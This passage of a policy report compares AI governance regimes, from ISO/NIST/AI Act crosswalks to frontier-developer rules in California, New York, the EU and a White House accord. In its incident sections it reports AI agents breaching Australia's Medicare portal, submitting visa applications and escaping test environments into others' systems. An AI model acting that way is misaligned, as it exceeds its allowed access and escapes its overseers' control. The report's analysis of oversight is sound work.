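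The 2026 amendments also deal with overlaps inside EU law. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where an existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can be excused from the matching AI duties. AI in machinery will come mainly under the machinery rules. The amendments restate an existing rule that a system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also meets those of the AI Act where the two overlap. These provisions do more than a crosswalk because they let a company meet one law by complying with another.

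### Reading the NIST crosswalk row by row

NIST's website also hosts a Microsoft-provided crosswalk from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001. It has NIST's outcomes in one column and ISO clauses in the other. It does not record how the two are related or why the mapper matched them.

One outcome, Govern 1.3, is that an organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, based on its risk tolerance. NIST's table matches this to ISO clauses 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment).

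Suppose the hiring software company has an ISO certificate. Its auditor should have checked that it has a repeatable method for rating AI risks, that it chose controls to treat them, and that it justified any of the 38 listed controls it left out. Someone checking Govern 1.3 would still have to find out whether the company puts more effort into riskier systems. The company might give the ranking software the same two-page assessment as an internal tool that suggests meeting times. The method would be repeatable, but the company's risk tolerance would not affect how much work each system received.

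A company could also meet Govern 1.3 without meeting the ISO clauses, for example by sending its riskier systems to a review board and letting managers approve the rest. An ISO auditor would still have to check that the board's ratings are consistent, that the company's controls follow from them, and that the company has a statement of applicability. Of the five relationships that NIST uses in its cybersecurity mappings, "intersects" probably best describes how Govern 1.3 relates to the ISO clauses, so evidence that a company meets one doesn't establish that it meets the other.

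Other rows match less closely, at least judging by the titles of the ISO clauses:

- **Retiring a system (Govern 1.7):** NIST wants procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. The only match is a clause on operating and monitoring them.
- **Bias (Measure 2.11):** NIST wants the organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The matches are two clauses on assessing effects on people and society. A company could describe how a biased ranking would hurt applicants without testing whether its software ranks women lower.
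- **Security (Measure 2.7):** NIST wants the organisation to evaluate the system's security and resilience. The seven matches cover subjects such as roles, data and objectives, and none has a title about security testing.
- **Testing and incidents (Govern 4.3):** NIST wants practices for testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information. The table lists nine clauses without indicating whether an organisation needs all of them.

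All the matches in these four rows are to Annex B, which explains how to carry out the standard's controls. A certified company can leave out a control if it justifies doing so, so it may never have done what a row points to. Anyone relying on the crosswalk therefore needs to see the company's statement of applicability as well as its certificate.

The table also contains small errors. Three ISO clauses appear under different titles in different rows, and Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches. The heading shows that the mapper worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published standard. Final drafts usually change little, so most of the matches probably still hold. But since August 2025, NIST's list has included a revised crosswalk for another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 23894, which replaced one based on a final draft.

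NIST states that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement, or that either document fully covers the other. Its staff review submissions before posting them, but the accuracy rule requires only that a crosswalk reflect NIST's own framework correctly, so a mistake about the ISO standard could pass. NIST generally advises preferring mappings that it has validated or that a document's owner produced, and Microsoft owns neither document.

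### Why an ISO certificate is not enough for the AI Act

Under EU law, if the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product complying with the standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. This is called presumption of conformity. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status under the AI Act. The European Commission explains that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and that it requested EN 18286 for this reason. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the certification company BSI, compare ISO/IEC 42001 with what Article 17 of the Act requires from a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market:

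| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, in BSI's assessment |
|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent |
| Design checks and testing for each system | Requirements for the company's processes, with optional controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
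| Reports of serious incidents to authorities | No equivalent |
| Procedures for communicating with regulators | No equivalent |

EN 18286 adds all of these. It also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the general ISO definition is about satisfying customers and other interested parties. Under the general definition, hiring software that quickly produces a short list might satisfy an employer even if it treats some applicants unfairly. EN 18286 makes the treatment of those applicants part of the quality assessment.

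Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff competence and records, so a certified company would not have to start again. BSI sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and so has an interest in presenting it as a good first step, but the clause comparison is specific enough for others to check.

The table also shows how two mappings of one standard can seem to disagree. Microsoft's crosswalk matches NIST's outcome on incidents to ISO guidance on communicating them, while BSI finds nothing in the ISO standard equivalent to the Act's duty to report serious incidents. Both can be right, because telling customers about a fault is different from reporting it to an authority. But someone who used the ISO standard to link NIST's framework to the Act might conclude that the company was meeting this duty.

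Even full compliance with EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for quality management. The company must show separately that the ranking software meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, though it can do much of this itself. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so Naderi and colleagues overstate the law when they tell viewers that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside assessment. The US Defense Department's experience with contractors that assessed themselves suggests that some self-assessments under the Act will be wrong.

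EN 18286 is also unlikely to become a common standard for companies outside the Act's high-risk rules. By BSI's count, an assessor could apply about 47 per cent of its clauses normally to a provider with no high-risk systems. The assessor would have to reinterpret another 37 per cent, and the remaining 16 per cent would lose their meaning.

### Merging 52 documents into one

Companies that use a crosswalk still have to read all the original documents. In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to replace such documents with a single list. They collected 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents by governments, standards bodies, industry groups and others, then condensed them into 258, partly by grouping similar ones. The list covers 34 topics under governance, safety, security, privacy,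 and detection and response.

Each merged recommendation has an "AI score", which shows how far it draws on guidance written specifically for AI. A company that already has a security programme can use the scores to find which recommendations are new.

Each merged recommendation replaces 30 originals on average, but few companies would have read all 52 documents. CSET more realistically compares the merged list with the more than 900 recommendations, from at least seven frameworks, that an organisation would otherwise need to cover the same ground. The merged list has over 70 per cent fewer recommendations than that. This saves reading time but does not reduce the number of audits, because no authority has agreed to accept the list in place of its own rules.

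Merging also loses detail. If one document requires a company to test a model for bias every three months, another before each release and a third "regularly", a single recommendation must either repeat one of these requirements or be vague. The framework, like many of its sources, also lacked practical detail. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) gathered more than 1,200 resources to supply it in a follow-up, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*. They acknowledge that the guidance is still one-size-fits-all, so a hospital and an online shop would each have to work out where it falls short for them.

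CSET's summary, *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, suggests using the framework to prioritise the practices most prominent across the source documents. This is a reasonable way to identify what experts agree on, but documents often borrow from each other, and a popular practice is not necessarily effective. Multi-factor authentication is a standard recommendation in cybersecurity guidance, yet it ranked last of the 11 controls in Marsh's insurance study.

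### How researchers checked their mappings

In 2025, West, Hubbard and Friedman of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law used NIST's four functions to compare two groups of documents without merging them. One group gives organisations practical instructions and includes ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. The other sets broad goals and includes White House orders and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. West and colleagues conclude that the frameworks complement each other. But organising the comparison by NIST's functions makes it easier to see what other frameworks share with NIST's than what they add.

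Dhiman's taxonomy, published in August 2026, sets out the differences between NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act on five dimensions, such as what each one governs and what evidence it produces. It then sorts their requirements into eight areas, including data, human oversight and monitoring. A company using the taxonomy would keep one register of controls and link each control to the requirements it serves. Dhiman says that treating an ISO certificate as proof of compliance with the Act is a "category error".

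The mappings had different kinds of checks:

| Mapping | Who made it | How its makers or NIST checked it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | NIST staff review against the rules for listing |
| NIST's framework to AI Verify, 2023 | NIST | The owner of one document made the mapping |
| NIST's generative AI profile to AI Verify, 2025 | Singapore's media and technology regulator | The owner of one document made the mapping |
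| Comparison of practical and high-level frameworks | West and colleagues | No check described in the executive summary |
| Merged list of 258 recommendations | Crichton and colleagues | Validation methods the researchers developed themselves |
| Unified taxonomy | Dhiman | Two worked examples, with no field test |

Dhiman's examples are a system that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first and one that scores credit applicants. They show that someone can use the taxonomy, but he chose them and applied the taxonomy himself. A stronger test would give the same product to several compliance teams and compare the registers they produce. Dhiman suggests testing the taxonomy on a range of real systems to see how many duplicated controls it removes and how many gaps it finds. The number of gaps would be more informative about safety, since a register could have no duplicates and still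 omit an important control.

### Certificates, costs and AI failures

Certificate counts are little help in judging how widely organisations use ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 ISO standards, including 96,709 certificates for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but no figure for ISO/IEC 42001.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covered four of its AI services. The first follow-up audit, a year later, found no departures from the standard. That does not show how often the four services gave customers wrong or harmful results. The original certificate also predates the international requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025.

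The European Union acknowledges in its amending law that late standards and late national arrangements made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected", but does not quantify that burden in its explanation of the delay. Dhiman expects a single register to save money but has not measured the saving.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials claims data. Because a certificate can cover only some of a company's services, researchers could reduce this problem by comparing failures in certified services with failures in similar uncertified services at the same company, before and after certification. Failure rates before certification would matter because companies may certify their most mature products first. The comparison would require companies to record AI failures consistently and share the records.

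### Whether to converge early

AI authorities could try to agree on common rules now, or wait until they know more about which practices work. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* argues for early coordination to avoid an "inconsistent patchwork" of frameworks. US cybersecurity regulation supports the argument, since dozens of agencies already had their own rules by the time the White House tried to harmonise them. Waiting can also delay protection. The EU postponed its duties for systems such as the ranking software by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

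The argument for waiting is that AI practice is immature. Crichton and colleagues call detailed recommendations a "moving target" because the technology changes quickly. One outcome in NIST's framework covers risks that are hard to assess with available techniques or have no metrics yet. If authorities adopt a common test for such a risk, they may all rely on one that doesn't work. Dhiman adds that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act only partly address general-purpose models and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

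Frameworks that agree with each other can still have the same gap. For example, assessments that cover one company or product at a time could miss a fault in a model that hundreds of companies use. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), a workshop report, recommended that operators of critical infrastructure track how their AI systems depend on one another.

Presumption of conformity makes a poor standard more harmful. If a cited standard contains a weak test, a company that passes it is presumed to comply with the law until an authority proves otherwise or the standards bodies revise the text. Pressure to finish the standards could make weak tests more likely. According to Longterm Wiki, the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that let some AI standards skip a separate final vote if an earlier vote was positive. The Commission still reviews each standard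 before citing it.

Agreeing early on common definitions and incident records is useful even while tests are changing, and it makes it easier to learn which tests work. NIST and Japan's AI safety institute started this way, publishing a comparison of their terminology in April 2024 and one of their concepts five months later. Agreeing early on the level of accuracy or robustness that makes a system safe enough is riskier, because a mistake would spread to everyone who uses the standard.

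The EU has finished the easier part first. EN 18286 builds on long experience of quality management in other industries, while the standards on accuracy and robustness were still drafts in July. Companies may perfect the part they can already certify and neglect the rest. The hiring software company, for example, could have an excellent written procedure for testing its product and still use poor tests.

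The EU's transition rules could preserve old practice more directly. If the company puts its ranking software on the market before the December 2027 deadline, it can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design after that date. Most AI products change too often for this exemption to last long, but a company with an ageing model would have a reason to put off replacing it.

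## Overlapping rules for frontier AI developers

Many companies sell products like the hiring software, but only a few train the most capable general-purpose models. These frontier developers now have five overlapping sets of rules and promises: their own frontier safety frameworks, a law in California, another in New York, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Four of the five already apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the fifth, New York's law, will apply to them from January 2027.

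### Five regimes for the same companies

AI companies write their own frontier safety frameworks. A framework usually covers a few severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. For each risk, the company sets a capability level and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Until recently, no law specifically required companies to keep these promises.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including security and the use of outside experts, but the company decides what to promise on each. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues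 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the right level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties by using revenue rather than computing power to define it, as California does, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

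The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta declined to sign it but must still obey the Act. The White House accord is a two-page pledge. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, did not sign it.

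| | Company frameworks | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The company's own frontier models | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Frontier models of six signatories |
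| **Risk assessment** | Tests against the company's own thresholds | Company sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk | Similar to California | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment |
| **Publication** | Varies | Framework, and a report with each new model | Framework, and a report with each new model | Full documents go to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | None specified |
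| **Incident deadline** | Varies | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| **Outside audit** | Varies | Not required, but the company must describe its use of third parties | Not required | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Required by the pledge |
| **Maximum penalty** | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | None |

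For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents, whatever their revenue, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

### Where company frameworks match older standards

The state laws build on the companies' own frameworks, so it matters whether those frameworks use terms in the same way as the standards regulators might map them to. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Oxford, compares 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, mainly the general standard ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894.

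The general standards and the developers' frameworks share a basic sequence. A company makes someone senior responsible, assesses its risks, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards and later revises the whole process. Each group also has something the other lacks. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, run an initial check on a model and investigate further if it shows early signs of a dangerous capability, a step the general standards rarely include. Some frameworks also provide for reporting serious incidents and for outsiders to stress-test safeguards. The standards cover whether the people responsible have enough staff and money, which most of the frameworks leave vague.

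The frameworks and the standards differ most over how much risk is too much. In the standards, a company judges a risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The frameworks instead tend to describe a capability in words, and rarely explain how it translates into a likelihood of harm.

Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Ten people a year would try to misuse such a model, and it raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If the company restricts access so that only one of the ten can use the model, the other nine still have a 0.1 per cent chance, and the expected number falls to 0.01 + (9 × 0.001) = 0.019 a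 year. The model has crossed the capability threshold in both cases, but the risk is about five times higher without the restriction.

"Risk" also has different meanings. ISO's standard for medical devices defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. In the open-access example, the model raises the expected number of attacks from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, adding 0.09. If a competitor's model had already raised the ten people's chance of success to 0.9 per cent each, the new model would add only 0.01. The public would still face 0.1 expected attacks a year, but the company could truthfully report a small marginal risk. If several companies each measured their models against the others', they could all report small marginal risks while the total risk rose.

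A mapper who matched documents by their wording would run into other traps:

| Term | In the risk-management standards | In the company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A search for risks, including new ones | Usually a list of risks chosen in advance |
| Risk level | A combination of consequences and likelihood | Often a tier of capability, which may not mean the same for two different risks |
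| Evaluation | A comparison of the analysed risk with the company's criteria | Usually a test of what the model can do |

Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards do not fully agree with each other either. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which could include a missed sales target. The paper calls for future frontier AI standards that combine the rigour of the older standards with the specific tests in the frameworks. Such standards would be more useful than a crosswalk, which can record that "threshold" has two meanings but cannot supply the missing estimate of likelihood. That estimate may be very hard to make, though, because nobody has records of attempts to build weapons with AI that compare to the billions of flight hours behind aviation's estimates.

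Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's only test of likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Two companies could read those words very differently and both comply.

### The Medicare breach under each regime

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mascellino groups OpenAI's disclosure with other cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

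SB 53 would probably not have required a report. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Tampering or theft:** someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
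- **Deception:** outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but the harm in the Medicare case was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. There is also no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but the result under it would probably have been the same, because New York amended it to resemble California's law.

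The EU code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, if the breach counted as serious and the code covered the model the agent ran on. Whether the code covers a model is less clear when the model is still in testing.

The deadlines would have been quite different if all three had applied. Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on 15 June and immediately recognised it as reportable:

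| Regime | Who would receive the report | Latest date | Whether the breach qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | New York's financial services department | 18 June | Probably not, and the Act was not in force |
| EU code | EU AI Office | 20 June | Possibly |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 30 June | Probably not |
| White House accord | Nobody specified | None | Not yet signed, and has no reporting duty |

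The actual reporting dates would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident, and could also depend on how quickly it decided that an incident had occurred. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description of New York's 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. Under that description, a company that investigated for three weeks before making that determination could report to New York after California's deadline of 15 days from discovery had passed.

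None of these regimes would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. If California had received a report, SB 53 would have let officials share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to report mainly on the organisation that holds the data, and the organisation running the portal could not report a breach it did not know about. Merging the regimes' deadlines would not have closed this gap.

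The regimes would also treat a stolen model differently. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the EU code would call for a report within five days, while SB 53 would not require one. SB 53 itself defines the same term in two ways. The definition in its whistleblower section covers a theft of weights that damages property, while the one in its reporting section covers a theft only if it causes death or injury.

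The White House has since taken up reporting, after another incident. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The government's AI task force then warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). Such a system could catch a breach like the Medicare one, which fell below the thresholds in the state laws. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

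### When compliance with one regime counts for another

A clause in California's law could prevent duplicate incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats the developer as compliant as long as it follows that rule. The federal rule does not have to require that California receive a copy of the report. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes a similar power for the office that will run New York's law. If both states designated the same rule, a single federal report could satisfy all three governments.

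This resembles reciprocity, but California would be accepting another government's rule, not its findings. California could still decide that the company had broken the rule and seek a penalty. The arrangement also runs in only one direction and covers only incidents. Nothing in SB 53 lets California accept a report made to New York or Brussels, or anyone else's assessment of a model's risks.

OpenAI had proposed a broader rule in an August 2025 letter to California's governor. It asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved the companies more work, but a signature would have counted as proof of compliance. A developer could have signed the EU code, failed to follow it, and still met California's requirements until the EU discovered the failure.

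Under the clause on federal guidance, if the White House published voluntary guidance on reporting and California designated it, a developer that chose to rely on it would break California law by failing to follow it. That would put a legal penalty behind a voluntary federal document, much as Ohio's data breach law gave legal weight to a voluntary NIST document. The federal government would have to publish the guidance first, since a state can't easily judge whether a rule is equivalent to its own without reading it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the government's framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential.

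Companies that used the designation clause might also stop reporting to California. The state would then have less information for its annual report on incidents, unless the federal government shared what it received.

Companies can save some work without any of these clauses. SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in the system card, the technical document it already publishes with a new model. The developer could reuse much of that text as evidence for New York and the EU, but each authority still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

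### Who audits the developers

The accord describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) summarises the text, which had no dates. In December the White House announced deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

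| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. Because these are internal standards, six companies could write six different ones, and clean reports on different companies would be hard to compare. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

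Each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the work, since the accord makes no other arrangement. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the reported text does not provide for a public body to license auditors, review their work or remove bad ones. Payment card companies use a similar arrangement with more supervision, and their assessors still passed several companies that then suffered breaches. In both systems, auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to avoid reporting problems.

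With only six clients available, an auditor who specialised in frontier models might lose a sixth of the market by losing one, whereas a payment card assessor who lost a merchant could find many others. But a government office could check all six reports, which nobody could do for millions of merchants.

Finding suitable auditors is also difficult. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. These ties do not show that an evaluator's tests are wrong, and someone worried about severe risks has a reason to look hard for them. But the ties could still affect whether politicians believe the results. An accounting firm might seem more neutral but know less about testing models.

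The accord allows companies to use an "auditor or evaluator", and these may do different jobs. An evaluator could test whether a model can break into a computer network, while an auditor could check whether the company ran its planned tests and acted on the results. If OpenAI had hired only an evaluator, it might have learned that its agent could breach the Medicare portal, but not why nobody had told the Australian government. A company needs both checks, but the accord does not clearly require both.

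New York dropped a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a dedicated office that charges fees to developers. This is a better way to pay for oversight because developers cannot switch to a more lenient office. A state could pay auditors the same way, by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditor itself.

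Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority regulates US stockbrokers and gets most of its funding from industry fees, but a federal agency oversees it. The comparison is reassuring only if a similar agency would oversee the AI body. RAND's researchers expected certification by an industry body to produce weaker security than government standards.

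### The antitrust obstacle

The signatories of the accord also agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to. US courts often accept joint technical standards but are much more suspicious when competitors agree to supply less of a product. Companies could probably agree to use the same test for hacking ability, but an agreement not to release any model above a certain score would restrict what customers can buy, even if the companies had good safety reasons for it.

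Companies already face this risk. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers may well lose, since competitors can hold the same opinion without making a deal. But a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say less to its rivals while the case continues.

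The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because companies could use an exemption to protect themselves from smaller competitors. A law that set the limit directly would largely avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of bargaining with its rivals. The card companies had less of this problem because their standard governed how merchants protected data, not how many cards anyone could issue.

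### What incident data exist

Governments have published almost no outcome data on frontier AI. From January 2027, California must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will combine the incidents and remove company names. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar report for New York. California exempts the original incident reports from its public records law, so outside researchers will probably see little more than totals.

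The totals may be close to zero because the definitions are narrow. The electricity industry's reporting standard, for example, produced very few reports in its first four years. From a count of zero critical incidents, no one could tell whether safeguards had worked well that year or there had been many near misses.

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own disclosures. Mascellino reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Outsiders cannot use these counts to rank the companies. If one company finds four incidents in 100,000 tests and another finds one in 5,000, the second has five times the rate. The most honest company may also look the worst, because a company that searches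 its records carefully will find more incidents.

Nobody seems to have ranked AI safeguards by their effect on real incidents, as insurers have begun to do for cybersecurity controls. Developers test safeguards before release, for example by trying to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. These tests are useful, but they are more like the paper test of Cyber Essentials than the evidence from insurance claims, because the testers choose the attacks.

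Better evidence is possible for some safeguards. A developer that runs thousands of tests a week could randomly assign them to two test environments, one with its usual protections and one with an extra barrier to the internet, and count how often models escaped from each. This would be easier than a cybersecurity trial because one company controls all the machines and can repeat the test quickly, but outsiders would struggle to do it without developers' help. For the catastrophic risks that SB 53 mainly addresses, researchers will have to rely on near misses, since the disasters themselves will hopefully remain too rare to provide enough data.

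SB 53 was meant to produce this kind of evidence. *Trust but Verify* calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". To address this, the law requires companies to disclose what they do and lets officials check it. But if its definition of an incident excludes a case like the Medicare breach, the law will miss much of the evidence that could show which practices work.

### One national rule or several state ones

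Companies argue that a single federal rule should replace state laws. They say a developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. They add that filling out fifty incident forms would waste the time of the people trying to fix the problem, and that the federal government knows more than a state about weapons and foreign spies. California applied a similar argument to its own cities in SB 53, which overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

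Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. A president generally cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, so a lasting change would need Congress or a court. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, summarises a White House proposal to override state laws. The proposal had not become law as of July 2026. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a deal with a federal agency could displace part of the law without a vote in Congress.

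The case for state laws is that Congress has not agreed on a replacement. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act today, the main remaining US commitment specific to catastrophic risks from frontier models would be the accord, which has no penalty or reporting deadline. *Trust but Verify* also argues that California's experience can provide real-world evidence for federal policy. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

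Both sides overstate their case somewhat. The state laws differ less than companies suggest, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a large developer can use much of the same paperwork for both. But that similarity also leaves less to learn from comparing the states. They also regulate the same few companies and the same models, so no one can see whether SB 53 makes Californians safer than New Yorkers. Researchers can still compare the information each state gets. New York's 72-hour reports might be too incomplete to use while California's 15-day reports show what went wrong, or California's might come too late to help anyone. Either finding would help Congress choose a deadline.

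Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states add to it. That would keep some of the duplication that companies complain about, but a state could then require reports of breaches that cause no injury without waiting for Congress to act. A federal law that overrode the states completely would save the most paperwork, but everyone would then depend on how well it defined an incident.

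## Testing AI models across borders

Frontier developers often release the same model in many countries at once. Each government concerned about a model could test it separately, or one could test it and the others could accept the result, which would be reciprocity for AI. No government seems to have formally agreed to such an arrangement, but nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government AI institutes whose goal is to make such tests comparable. In the network's first joint exercise, skilled teams got noticeably different results for the same model.

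### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

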